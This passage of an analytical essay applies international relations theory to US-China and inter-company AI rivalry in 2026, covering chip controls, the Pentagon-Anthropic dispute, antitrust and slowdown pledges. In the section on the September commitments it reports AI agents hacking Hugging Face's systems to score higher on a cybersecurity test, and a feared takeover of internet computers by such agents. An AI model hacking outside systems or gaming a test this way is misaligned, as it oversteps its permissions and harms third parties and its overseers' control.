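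The chip controls depend mostly on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese start-up can't escape them by behaving well. In guidance issued in May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company operates.

The controls also rely on a list of enemies that long predates frontier AI. They apply to countries under an American arms embargo, which China has been under since the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The list also includes Belarus and Cuba, which have no frontier developers, but not France, which has the AI company Mistral. A realist could fairly reply that Washington would not have written these rules to stop Cuba.

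Naming a rival as an enemy doesn't fix how harshly a government treats it. In January 2026 the United States loosened its policy on selling certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials stopped presuming they would refuse a licence and began considering each application separately. Under the Federal Register text (2026), applicants still had to list remote users from China and seven other places, among them North Korea and Venezuela.

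### The rule on remote access

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can still rent them in a foreign data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries.

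The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. Linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by spreading its work among them. Centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

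Suppliers also need a licence to send these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the government considers smuggling likely. Singapore was a founding signatory of the Pax Silica coalition, but that didn't exempt it. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt, so an American cloud provider in Singapore can avoid a requirement that applies to its Singaporean competitor.

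The government's best-known evidence concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The criminal investigation is still open, but the rule doesn't depend on its outcome. Renting chips from abroad was already a widely known gap in the controls, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill to close it.

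It is harder to say who in the government did the naming. BIS (2026) unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it didn't write. The week before, the treasury secretary had accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a quarrel with China, and said he understood both sides. Schmitt imagined a sovereign deciding who the enemy was, but here two departments disagreed about how urgently to act against the same company.

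The rule could have large effects on Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can cheaply copy part of the second model's ability. The American government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and China has replied that the United States wants a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

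Much of the evidence comes from the American developers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The claims rest on account records that outsiders cannot inspect, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. Even complete records would not show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is also a common way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models.

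If the charge is true, a customer committed an obvious commercial wrong by breaking its contract to help a competitor. Anthropic argued that this was also a national security matter, because distillation could weaken the chip controls and produce capable models without the original's safeguards. Both concerns are reasonable, but they would apply equally to a French or American company that did the same thing. The accusation becomes a case of enemy designation when the copying is considered a threat because of the copier's nationality.

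Two-sided competition also looks different if copying is easy. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare argue that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, who can copy, distil or reverse-engineer the leader's work. An American official might take this as a reason for stricter protection, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that the lead is worth what the country gives up to keep it.

### China's objections and countermeasures

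The Chinese foreign ministry called the remote-access rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry complained that the United States had "generalized the concept of national security" and interfered in trade between China and other countries. The ministry asked for consultation and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

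The first complaint describes the controls accurately. A contract between a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer may involve no American company, yet Washington regulates it by controlling the chips. The second identifies a real problem with controls on general-purpose technology. Almost any advanced computer could help an army, so a government that restricts whatever might have a military use has no obvious place to stop. American officials can answer that armies do use these computers, and that there is no reliable way to tell how each customer will use them.

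Beijing also has a broad idea of security. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, a 2026 comparison of AI policy in the United States, the EU and China, finds that the Chinese government treats threats from AI as challenges to social stability and national development, while the American government treats them more as risks that institutions and markets can manage. China objects to what Washington does to companies outside the United States, and this finding doesn't answer that objection. But some of China's countermeasures also reach beyond its own borders.

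In June 2026, after the Pentagon added companies in electric vehicles, robotics and AI to its list of Chinese military companies, China placed ten American companies under export controls and barred its government agencies from buying from 46. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) describes the export ban as worldwide. One of the ten companies, MP Materials, runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States, and the US government has invested in it to reduce dependence on China. Analysts still thought the measures largely symbolic and limited enough to avoid damaging the wider relationship, which is how Wendt would expect a rival to retaliate.

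In October China proposed restrictions or bans on the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would let the government restrict exports of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or certain world-leading abilities. It would ban exports of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw the proposal as a response to Western restrictions on key technologies.

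The draft names technologies but no countries, so its export controls don't single out an enemy. A French buyer of a restricted Chinese model would face the same obstacle as an American one. This suggests that some restrictions would exist even if the Chinese and American governments trusted each other more, since a state may want to keep a valuable or dangerous technology from everyone.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

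In March 2026 the American government used a power of designation against Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept that language. The company refused on the 26th.

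On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On 6 March officials ordered its products removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this sequence from the appeals court's opinion.

Hegseth relied on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude risky technology suppliers. Congress had passed it amid alarm about Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic under a second law, and the company challenged the two decisions in different courts.

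The courts reached opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under the second law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that it was a security risk for the department or its contractors to integrate Claude into the department's systems. It accepted the government's argument that the danger lay in Anthropic's ability to influence its models.

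Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warns that other American firms could suffer for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected on 20 November that the court would rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling remained in force.

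The Pentagon has a serious argument that a commander who depends on a model needs to know it will work, and that a supplier that forbids certain uses and controls updates could make it fail at a bad moment. That is a good reason to buy from someone else and to keep contractors from building the same model into military systems. But Anthropic could already influence its models, and had already prohibited these uses, before the Pentagon called it a risk. Only the demand and the refusal were new. The government could say that the refusal revealed how the company might behave in a crisis, but the timing would also fit a claim by Anthropic that it was being punished for refusing.

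International relations theory assumes that no authority stands above the two sides, but here a court did. Anthropic could demand reasons, challenge the evidence and win in one courtroom while losing in another. It could also have avoided the designation by accepting a contract term, whereas a Chinese developer can't change its nationality by agreeing to a contract. The June order cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's best models came only three months after the Pentagon declared Claude too risky for its own systems. Schmitt's categories of friend and enemy don't easily fit a company that the state treats both as a danger to its military and as an asset to deny to foreigners. The two decisions make more sense as attempts to control the same technology.

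Securitization theory fits the case better because the audience is unusually easy to identify. The government made a claim about security, and judges had to decide whether to accept it. But the courts ruled on different questions, the California court on retaliation for speech and the appeals court on whether the record supported a finding of risk under a different statute.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

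Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of an American race with China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". In the same passage, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he says that the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West, that many of the people telling it profit from it, and that the real race to artificial general intelligence is mainly between American companies. He also fears that telling the story could make it true. He traced its spread with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), the basis of Transformer's account.

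The story could create the race only if companies spread it, American policy changed because of it, and China responded by racing. The evidence for each of these steps is weaker than the evidence for the one before.

There is good evidence that companies spread the warning about China. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. OpenAI's submission on the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules. The warning served the companies' commercial interests, but it also had a basis in Chinese policy. The American alarm began in 2017, the year China's government announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

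The effect on American policy is harder to isolate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use the race to justify a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safeguards to stay ahead. In 2024, for example, opponents of a California bill on safety testing said it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill but gave other reasons in his veto message, mainly that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used. The campaign may still have influenced him.

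The idea of a race with China has been used to support opposite policies on chip exports. The Biden administration restricted exports so that China would lose the race. David Sacks, who was Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that America would win if the world, including China, ran on American chips. Anthropic wants stricter controls and Nvidia wants looser ones, and both appeal to the competition with China. Belief in a race therefore can't by itself explain which policy a government chooses. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The race seems to serve more as a way to get a chosen policy approved.

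The argument is weakest on China's response. Beijing's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading the technology through the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its latest five-year plan, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. It has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a national project on the American model would require. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

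This evidence supports the claim that the race is a fiction, but it counts against the claim that the fiction creates the race, because years of American talk seem not to have made Beijing race. Such talk could still provoke a race later, and Rendall and colleagues warn against provoking one that has not fully begun. But China's failure to race so far is not evidence that it will race later.

Even if China did start racing, one would still have to separate the effects of what Americans said from the effects of what they did. A developer that can't buy American chips has good reason to want Chinese ones, regardless of what Amodei writes in an essay. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese responses provoke each other, which could happen without much rhetoric. The two causes are easiest to tell apart when they move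 in different directions. In early 2026 Washington loosened some chip controls while its stated goal remained global dominance. If China's effort to replace American chips had then eased, that would suggest the controls mattered more than the language. But the change covered only some chips, and the administration tightened other controls within the year, so the episode is a poor test.

Chinese officials pay attention to the language. When Amodei called in September 2026 for slower AI development, and for the United States to keep slowing China down, the foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering" and Global Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook". A hostile reply from a ministry does not show that China has decided to spend more on AI. But rhetoric could matter without changing anyone's capabilities. In a trust dilemma, restraint makes sense for a government only if it is confident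 enough that its rival will also show restraint, and rhetoric could lower its confidence below that level.

The most useful evidence would come from inside China's policy debates, and there is at least one example. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told her that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One conversation can't show how common this is, but it suggests that researchers should look for the effect in disputes over Chinese safety rules as well as in China's spending.

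## Cooperation and rivalry among AI developers

If the AI race is mainly between American companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh argues, then models of racing states may describe OpenAI and Anthropic better than the United States and China. Some race models already apply to companies. Armstrong and colleagues wrote about "teams" of any kind, and Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies.

The comparison between firms and states is older than AI. Kenneth Waltz took much of his theory of international politics from economics. He likened states under anarchy to firms in a market, but noted that firms cease to exist far more often than states do.

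### Where companies differ from states

Unlike states, companies are subject to a government. American developers can sue each other for breaking contracts, and the federal government can stop any of them from selling a model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counts two occasions within five weeks last summer when the government restricted or delayed access to frontier models.

A government can also change the game between companies by fining any that race. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company's payoff is 4 if both companies hold back, 5 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. A fine of more than 1 makes racing alone worth less than joint restraint, which turns the game into a trust dilemma. A fine of more than 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. States have no government above them to impose such fines.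 The American government could fine American developers, but no American law yet penalises a developer simply for moving fast.

Staff and ideas move between companies much more freely than between hostile states. Most of the leading American developers are in California, where courts refuse to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic, and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines. People who change jobs take ideas with them, which makes it hard for any company to keep a lead.

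Amodei tries to use workers' mobility between AI companies to spread safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has reason to view his own strategy favourably, but the effect he describes is at least plausible, and states have no equivalent way to influence each other's practices.

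Developers also invest in their competitors and supply them. Google owns part of Anthropic and provides it with chips, although its Gemini models compete with Claude. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic too. States often trade with their enemies, but they have no equivalent to owning part of a competitor.

These investments should make a race safer, though probably only slightly, because an investor gains something when its rival wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A company that cared only about money and owned a tenth of its rival would have an enmity of 0.9 instead of 1.

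Finally, a company can fail without anyone being conquered. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot start-up, in 2024, nobody's physical safety was at stake. A company should therefore be able to risk more for the sake of restraint than a state could. But as Waltz observed, companies die more often than states. A country that falls a year behind in AI will still exist, whereas a company that has promised to pay for vast data centres might not, and its executives may be more afraid of losing than most governments are.

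### What competition law forbids

Governments can agree by treaty to slow AI development, but American companies that make the same agreement may violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output, and they could view an agreement to hold back better models as one.

Concern for safety is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers who had agreed not to bid against one another on price argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Regulators also have some reason to suspect rivals who say they are cooperating for the public good. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay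 pollution controls, and the companies settled.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of AI development would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that his company would not wait for one. The alleged victims include people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

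AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), meaning that the leading companies wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

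Others doubt an exemption is necessary. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors debate whether existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow cooperation on safety. It can probably recognise some kinds. For example, an agreement to run the same safety tests would be much easier to defend than one on release dates.

The critics are right that an exemption would let the largest companies decide how fast everyone's technology improves. A legal speed limit would avoid that problem. It would bind companies that never agreed to it, and companies could obey it without conspiring. Amodei has moved in this direction with his November essay, which proposes legislation that would include speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI.

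Until such a law exists, the safest way for a company to influence its rivals' pace is to slow down publicly on its own and hope that they follow. American courts do not treat similar behaviour as illegal unless the companies agreed to it. Companies therefore have to rely on signals where states could sign an agreement.

### What carries over from interstate rivalry

Companies still fear falling behind. In July 2026 employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that describes each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It had 1,224 signatures, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text. Of the first 1,134 people to sign, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, so staff at more than one company share this fear.

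Companies also have trouble checking each other's promises. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A competitor relying on OpenAI's assurances in the meantime could not have checked them. Companies leak more than governments, since disaffected employees can talk to reporters without facing a treason charge, but a leak months later is little help to a rival deciding today whether to hold back.

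Enforcement is weakest across borders. An American court can fine Anthropic or OpenAI, but it has little power over Chinese developers such as Moonshot or DeepSeek. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, American law could delay American developers by only about that long before Chinese ones caught up, unless China slowed down too. Slowing down both countries' developers would take an agreement between the two states.

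### The commitments of September 2026

In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its own training for two weeks because of the breach (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Altman said the company had been forced to pause, and that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society adapted (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). By early September Anthropic had also paused some training after hacks by rogue agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

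On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over computers across the entire internet.

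Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democracies would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

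Altman agreed within hours that developers needed to pace the frontier, and said OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk wrote "Dario is right." Seventeen days later, six companies signed an accord at the White House.

| Document | Who backed it | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement, July | 1,224 employees of frontier developers | Nothing; they asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI if necessary |
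| Amodei's essay and the replies, September | Amodei, Altman and Musk | Anthropic and OpenAI would admit outside evaluators; Musk promised nothing specific |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside audits, board oversight, and regular meetings on standards |

None of these documents limits how fast AI may be developed. The accord was voluntary and created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though it allowed that laws might eventually make sense. Its six signatories did not include Microsoft, Amazon, France's Mistral or any Chinese developer.

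US leaders welcomed the promises about safety but rejected slowing down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted developers held accountable but thought it important to stay ahead. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

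Some American legislators wanted more. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the sponsors of what they consider the three strongest state laws, called the summer's incidents a "warning shot".

In China, the state-owned Global Times took the executives' calls as a commercial manoeuvre. Its *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the same companies were moving faster on computing power, new models and preparations to sell shares. The newspaper is not neutral, but the observation is fair. On the day of the accord, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. However, Altman also said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

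Experts had doubted that Trump and Xi would agree to an AI slowdown when they met later that month (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). The two governments did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised.

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, but the executives' statements in September cannot settle whether it is one. A company in a trust dilemma would call for joint restraint because it wanted restraint, while a company in a prisoner's dilemma that meant to race would make the same call in the hope that the others would slow down. To tell the two apart, a rival has to look for something that an insincere company would not have done.

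### Anthropic's delay as a signal

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

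The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's postponement of one training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate is small largely because Anthropic continued its research, so its staff and existing models could keep finding better methods.

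Another of Anthropic's promises could matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. By the group's estimate, continuing to do this as AI research accelerates would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, but it makes sense that a repeated wait would matter more than a single delay, because it slows every round in which AI helps to build better AI.

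Even a delay with little direct effect could be useful if it persuaded others that Anthropic was serious. In international relations, a costly signal is an action that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to take. James Fearon distinguished two kinds in 1997. A state can sink costs by spending resources up front that it can't recover, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word.

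Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Anthropic is sincere and will go on restraining itself. Suppose also that a sincere company would delay a training run with a probability of 0.8. If an insincere company would delay with a probability of 0.1, seeing the delay should raise the rival's confidence to 89 percent. If an insincere company would delay with a probability of 0.5, the rival's confidence should rise only to 62 percent. Restraint in the original trust dilemma required more than 67 percent confidence, so the delay would be enough only in the first case.

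The delay looks more like the second. Even an insincere company would want to protect its weights from thieves, and it might expect to gain customers, recruits or political goodwill by appearing careful. Rivals also learned of the delay from Anthropic itself and could not know when it had originally intended to start.

The delay probably cost Anthropic something. Amodei's view that it was substantial is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate, because a model that arrives six weeks late can lose sales to a competitor even if the delay hardly changes when AI becomes dangerous. The delay may therefore matter more as evidence to rivals of Anthropic's intentions than as a contribution to safety.

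Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, which is a stronger signal because it ties the company's hands. The evaluators could later contradict the company, so an insincere developer would have good reason to keep them out. They could also confirm a future delay, which would make sinking costs a more informative signal too.

Beijing will be harder to persuade. The AI Futures Project recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants to keep the chip export controls. According to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Chinese experts had already interpreted his September proposal as a way to contain China. Six weeks of restraint by a company that still wants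 to deny China chips will not do much to change their minds.

The reactions of other American developers will be a better test. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard may use a leader's pause to catch up. If OpenAI or Google instead postponed a comparable training run for similar reasons, the first delay would have achieved more than its direct effect.

### When rivals help one another with safety

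Developers had already found easier ways to cooperate before 2026. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to advance research on the safety of advanced models and develop common safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Under an agreement announced in 2025, members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

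Sharing warnings works partly because the sender gives up so little. A trick that gets round one model's safeguards will often work on others, so a company that discovers one can protect its competitors without revealing how it trains its own models. It also has a selfish reason to warn them, since a disaster at one company could bring regulation on all of them. In the Unix case, companies wanted partners for a common standard but were reluctant to strengthen close rivals. That concern is much weaker for a warning about a security flaw than for an agreement about the pace of development.

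The forum cannot inspect or punish its members. It is also a poor place to coordinate a slowdown. To check whether its rivals were slowing down, a company would ask about the size and timing of their next models, and competition law makes it risky for rivals to exchange that kind of information.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield anticipated much of this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which they wrote while affiliated with OpenAI. They argued that customers, liability law and regulation normally push companies to make safe products, but that these pressures may be too weak in AI. Customers often can't judge how safe a system is, some of the harm falls on other people, and regulators lack information. Companies then face a collective action problem, in which each would like the whole industry to be careful but may lose by being careful alone.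 The paper identifies five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the trust dilemma:

| Condition | What it changes | How it applied in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The probability that the rival will cooperate | Outside evaluators could raise it |
| Shared upside | The value of joint restraint | Developers would gain time to study models that are now capable enough to teach them something |
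| Low exposure | The loss from restraint against a racing rival | Small leads make even a short delay risky |
| Low advantage | The gain from racing alone | Staff who change jobs make leads short-lived |
| Shared downside | The harm from joint racing | Amodei urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it |

The small leads in the table reduce what a company can win by racing, but they also mean that a careful company can lose its place within weeks. The net effect depends on how much customers and investors reward the leading company.

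The 2019 paper recommended changing these conditions instead of treating the race as fixed. The forum has done this for shared safety research, where a company loses little if it cooperates and others don't. Neither the forum nor the accord protects a company that slows down alone.

### What the simulation games predicted

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which players act as governments and companies trying to develop transformative AI, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu. The findings come from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. An independent specialist questioned the three lead facilitators about the patterns they had seen.

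Companies usually sided with their home governments, so the United States and China competed largely through their companies. The companies also raced one another, and often stressed safety when talking to governments while neglecting it internally. Cooperation was hard and usually came only when a government imposed it, through a public-private partnership in the United States or nationalisation in China. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down.

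These patterns come from the recollections of three people who helped run the game and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The three also built the game around a race, so it is unsurprising that players raced. The patterns are more useful as predictions to check against later events than as evidence.

American and Chinese developers remain divided by nationality, and the United States still competes mainly through private companies. Segal notes that in February 2026 OpenAI researchers thought it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budget of nearly every country. A report that OpenAI had dismissed internal warnings also fits the pattern of companies talking about safety more than they practise it.

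The games were less accurate about how American companies would get on with their own government. Players often argued over autonomous weapons but settled by trading policy or resources, whereas the Pentagon and Anthropic ended up in court. The facilitators also expected the government to initiate cooperation. But in 2026 the heads of three rival developers called for a slower pace, while the administration opposed a slowdown and dismissed the companies' request for permission to coordinate one.

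## What it takes for rivals to form a security regime

American law can slow American developers but has little power over Chinese ones, so lasting restraint at the frontier would require an arrangement between the two governments while they remain rivals. Scholars of international relations call such an arrangement a security regime, and they argue that rivals can form one only under demanding conditions.

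### Regimes and why states want them

In Stephen Krasner's standard 1982 definition, a regime consists of "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge". The nuclear non-proliferation system has all four. Its principle is that the spread of nuclear weapons makes the world more dangerous, and its main norm is that states without the bomb should not acquire it. Its rules require those states to declare their nuclear material and admit inspectors. One of its procedures is a conference every five years at which members review the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

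Jervis applied the idea to war and arms in *Security Regimes*, published the same year. A security regime is a set of rules and shared expectations under which rivals restrain themselves because they believe the others will too. Jervis added that the cooperation must go beyond short-run self-interest, so two states that stay at peace only because each fears the other don't have a regime.

Members of an alliance promise to help one another against an outsider, whereas members of a security regime restrain themselves towards one another. States also hold back in a balance of power, but only because others block them, and they will act when they see a safe opportunity. A treaty can record a regime's rules without creating the expectation of compliance that makes them work. Most of the world's governments renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, but few then based their military plans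 on the others keeping the promise.

Keohane, the institutionalist, explained in *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982) why selfish states might want a regime. He compared world politics to a market in which nobody can enforce a contract and sellers know more than buyers about what they are selling, so many deals that would benefit both sides never happen. A regime gives states information, discourages cheating and makes each new bargain easier to negotiate. For example, with a standing procedure for reporting AI accidents, two governments would not have to work out during a crisis who should call whom.

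Keohane's best evidence for cooperation came from trade, money and oil, but Jervis thought cooperation on security was harder because a mistake can be fatal. A government that catches a partner cheating on tariffs has lost some revenue and can retaliate next year, but one that discovers a secret weapons programme too late may not get another chance. The security dilemma also makes cooperation harder.

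### Jervis's four conditions

Jervis set out four conditions for a security regime to form. They correspond loosely to the payoffs and beliefs in the trust dilemma:

| Jervis's condition | Equivalent in the trust dilemma |
|---|---|
| The great powers prefer a regulated environment to one in which each acts alone | Joint restraint is worth more than joint racing |
| Each believes that the others also value mutual security and cooperation | Each puts the chance of its rival's restraint above the threshold |
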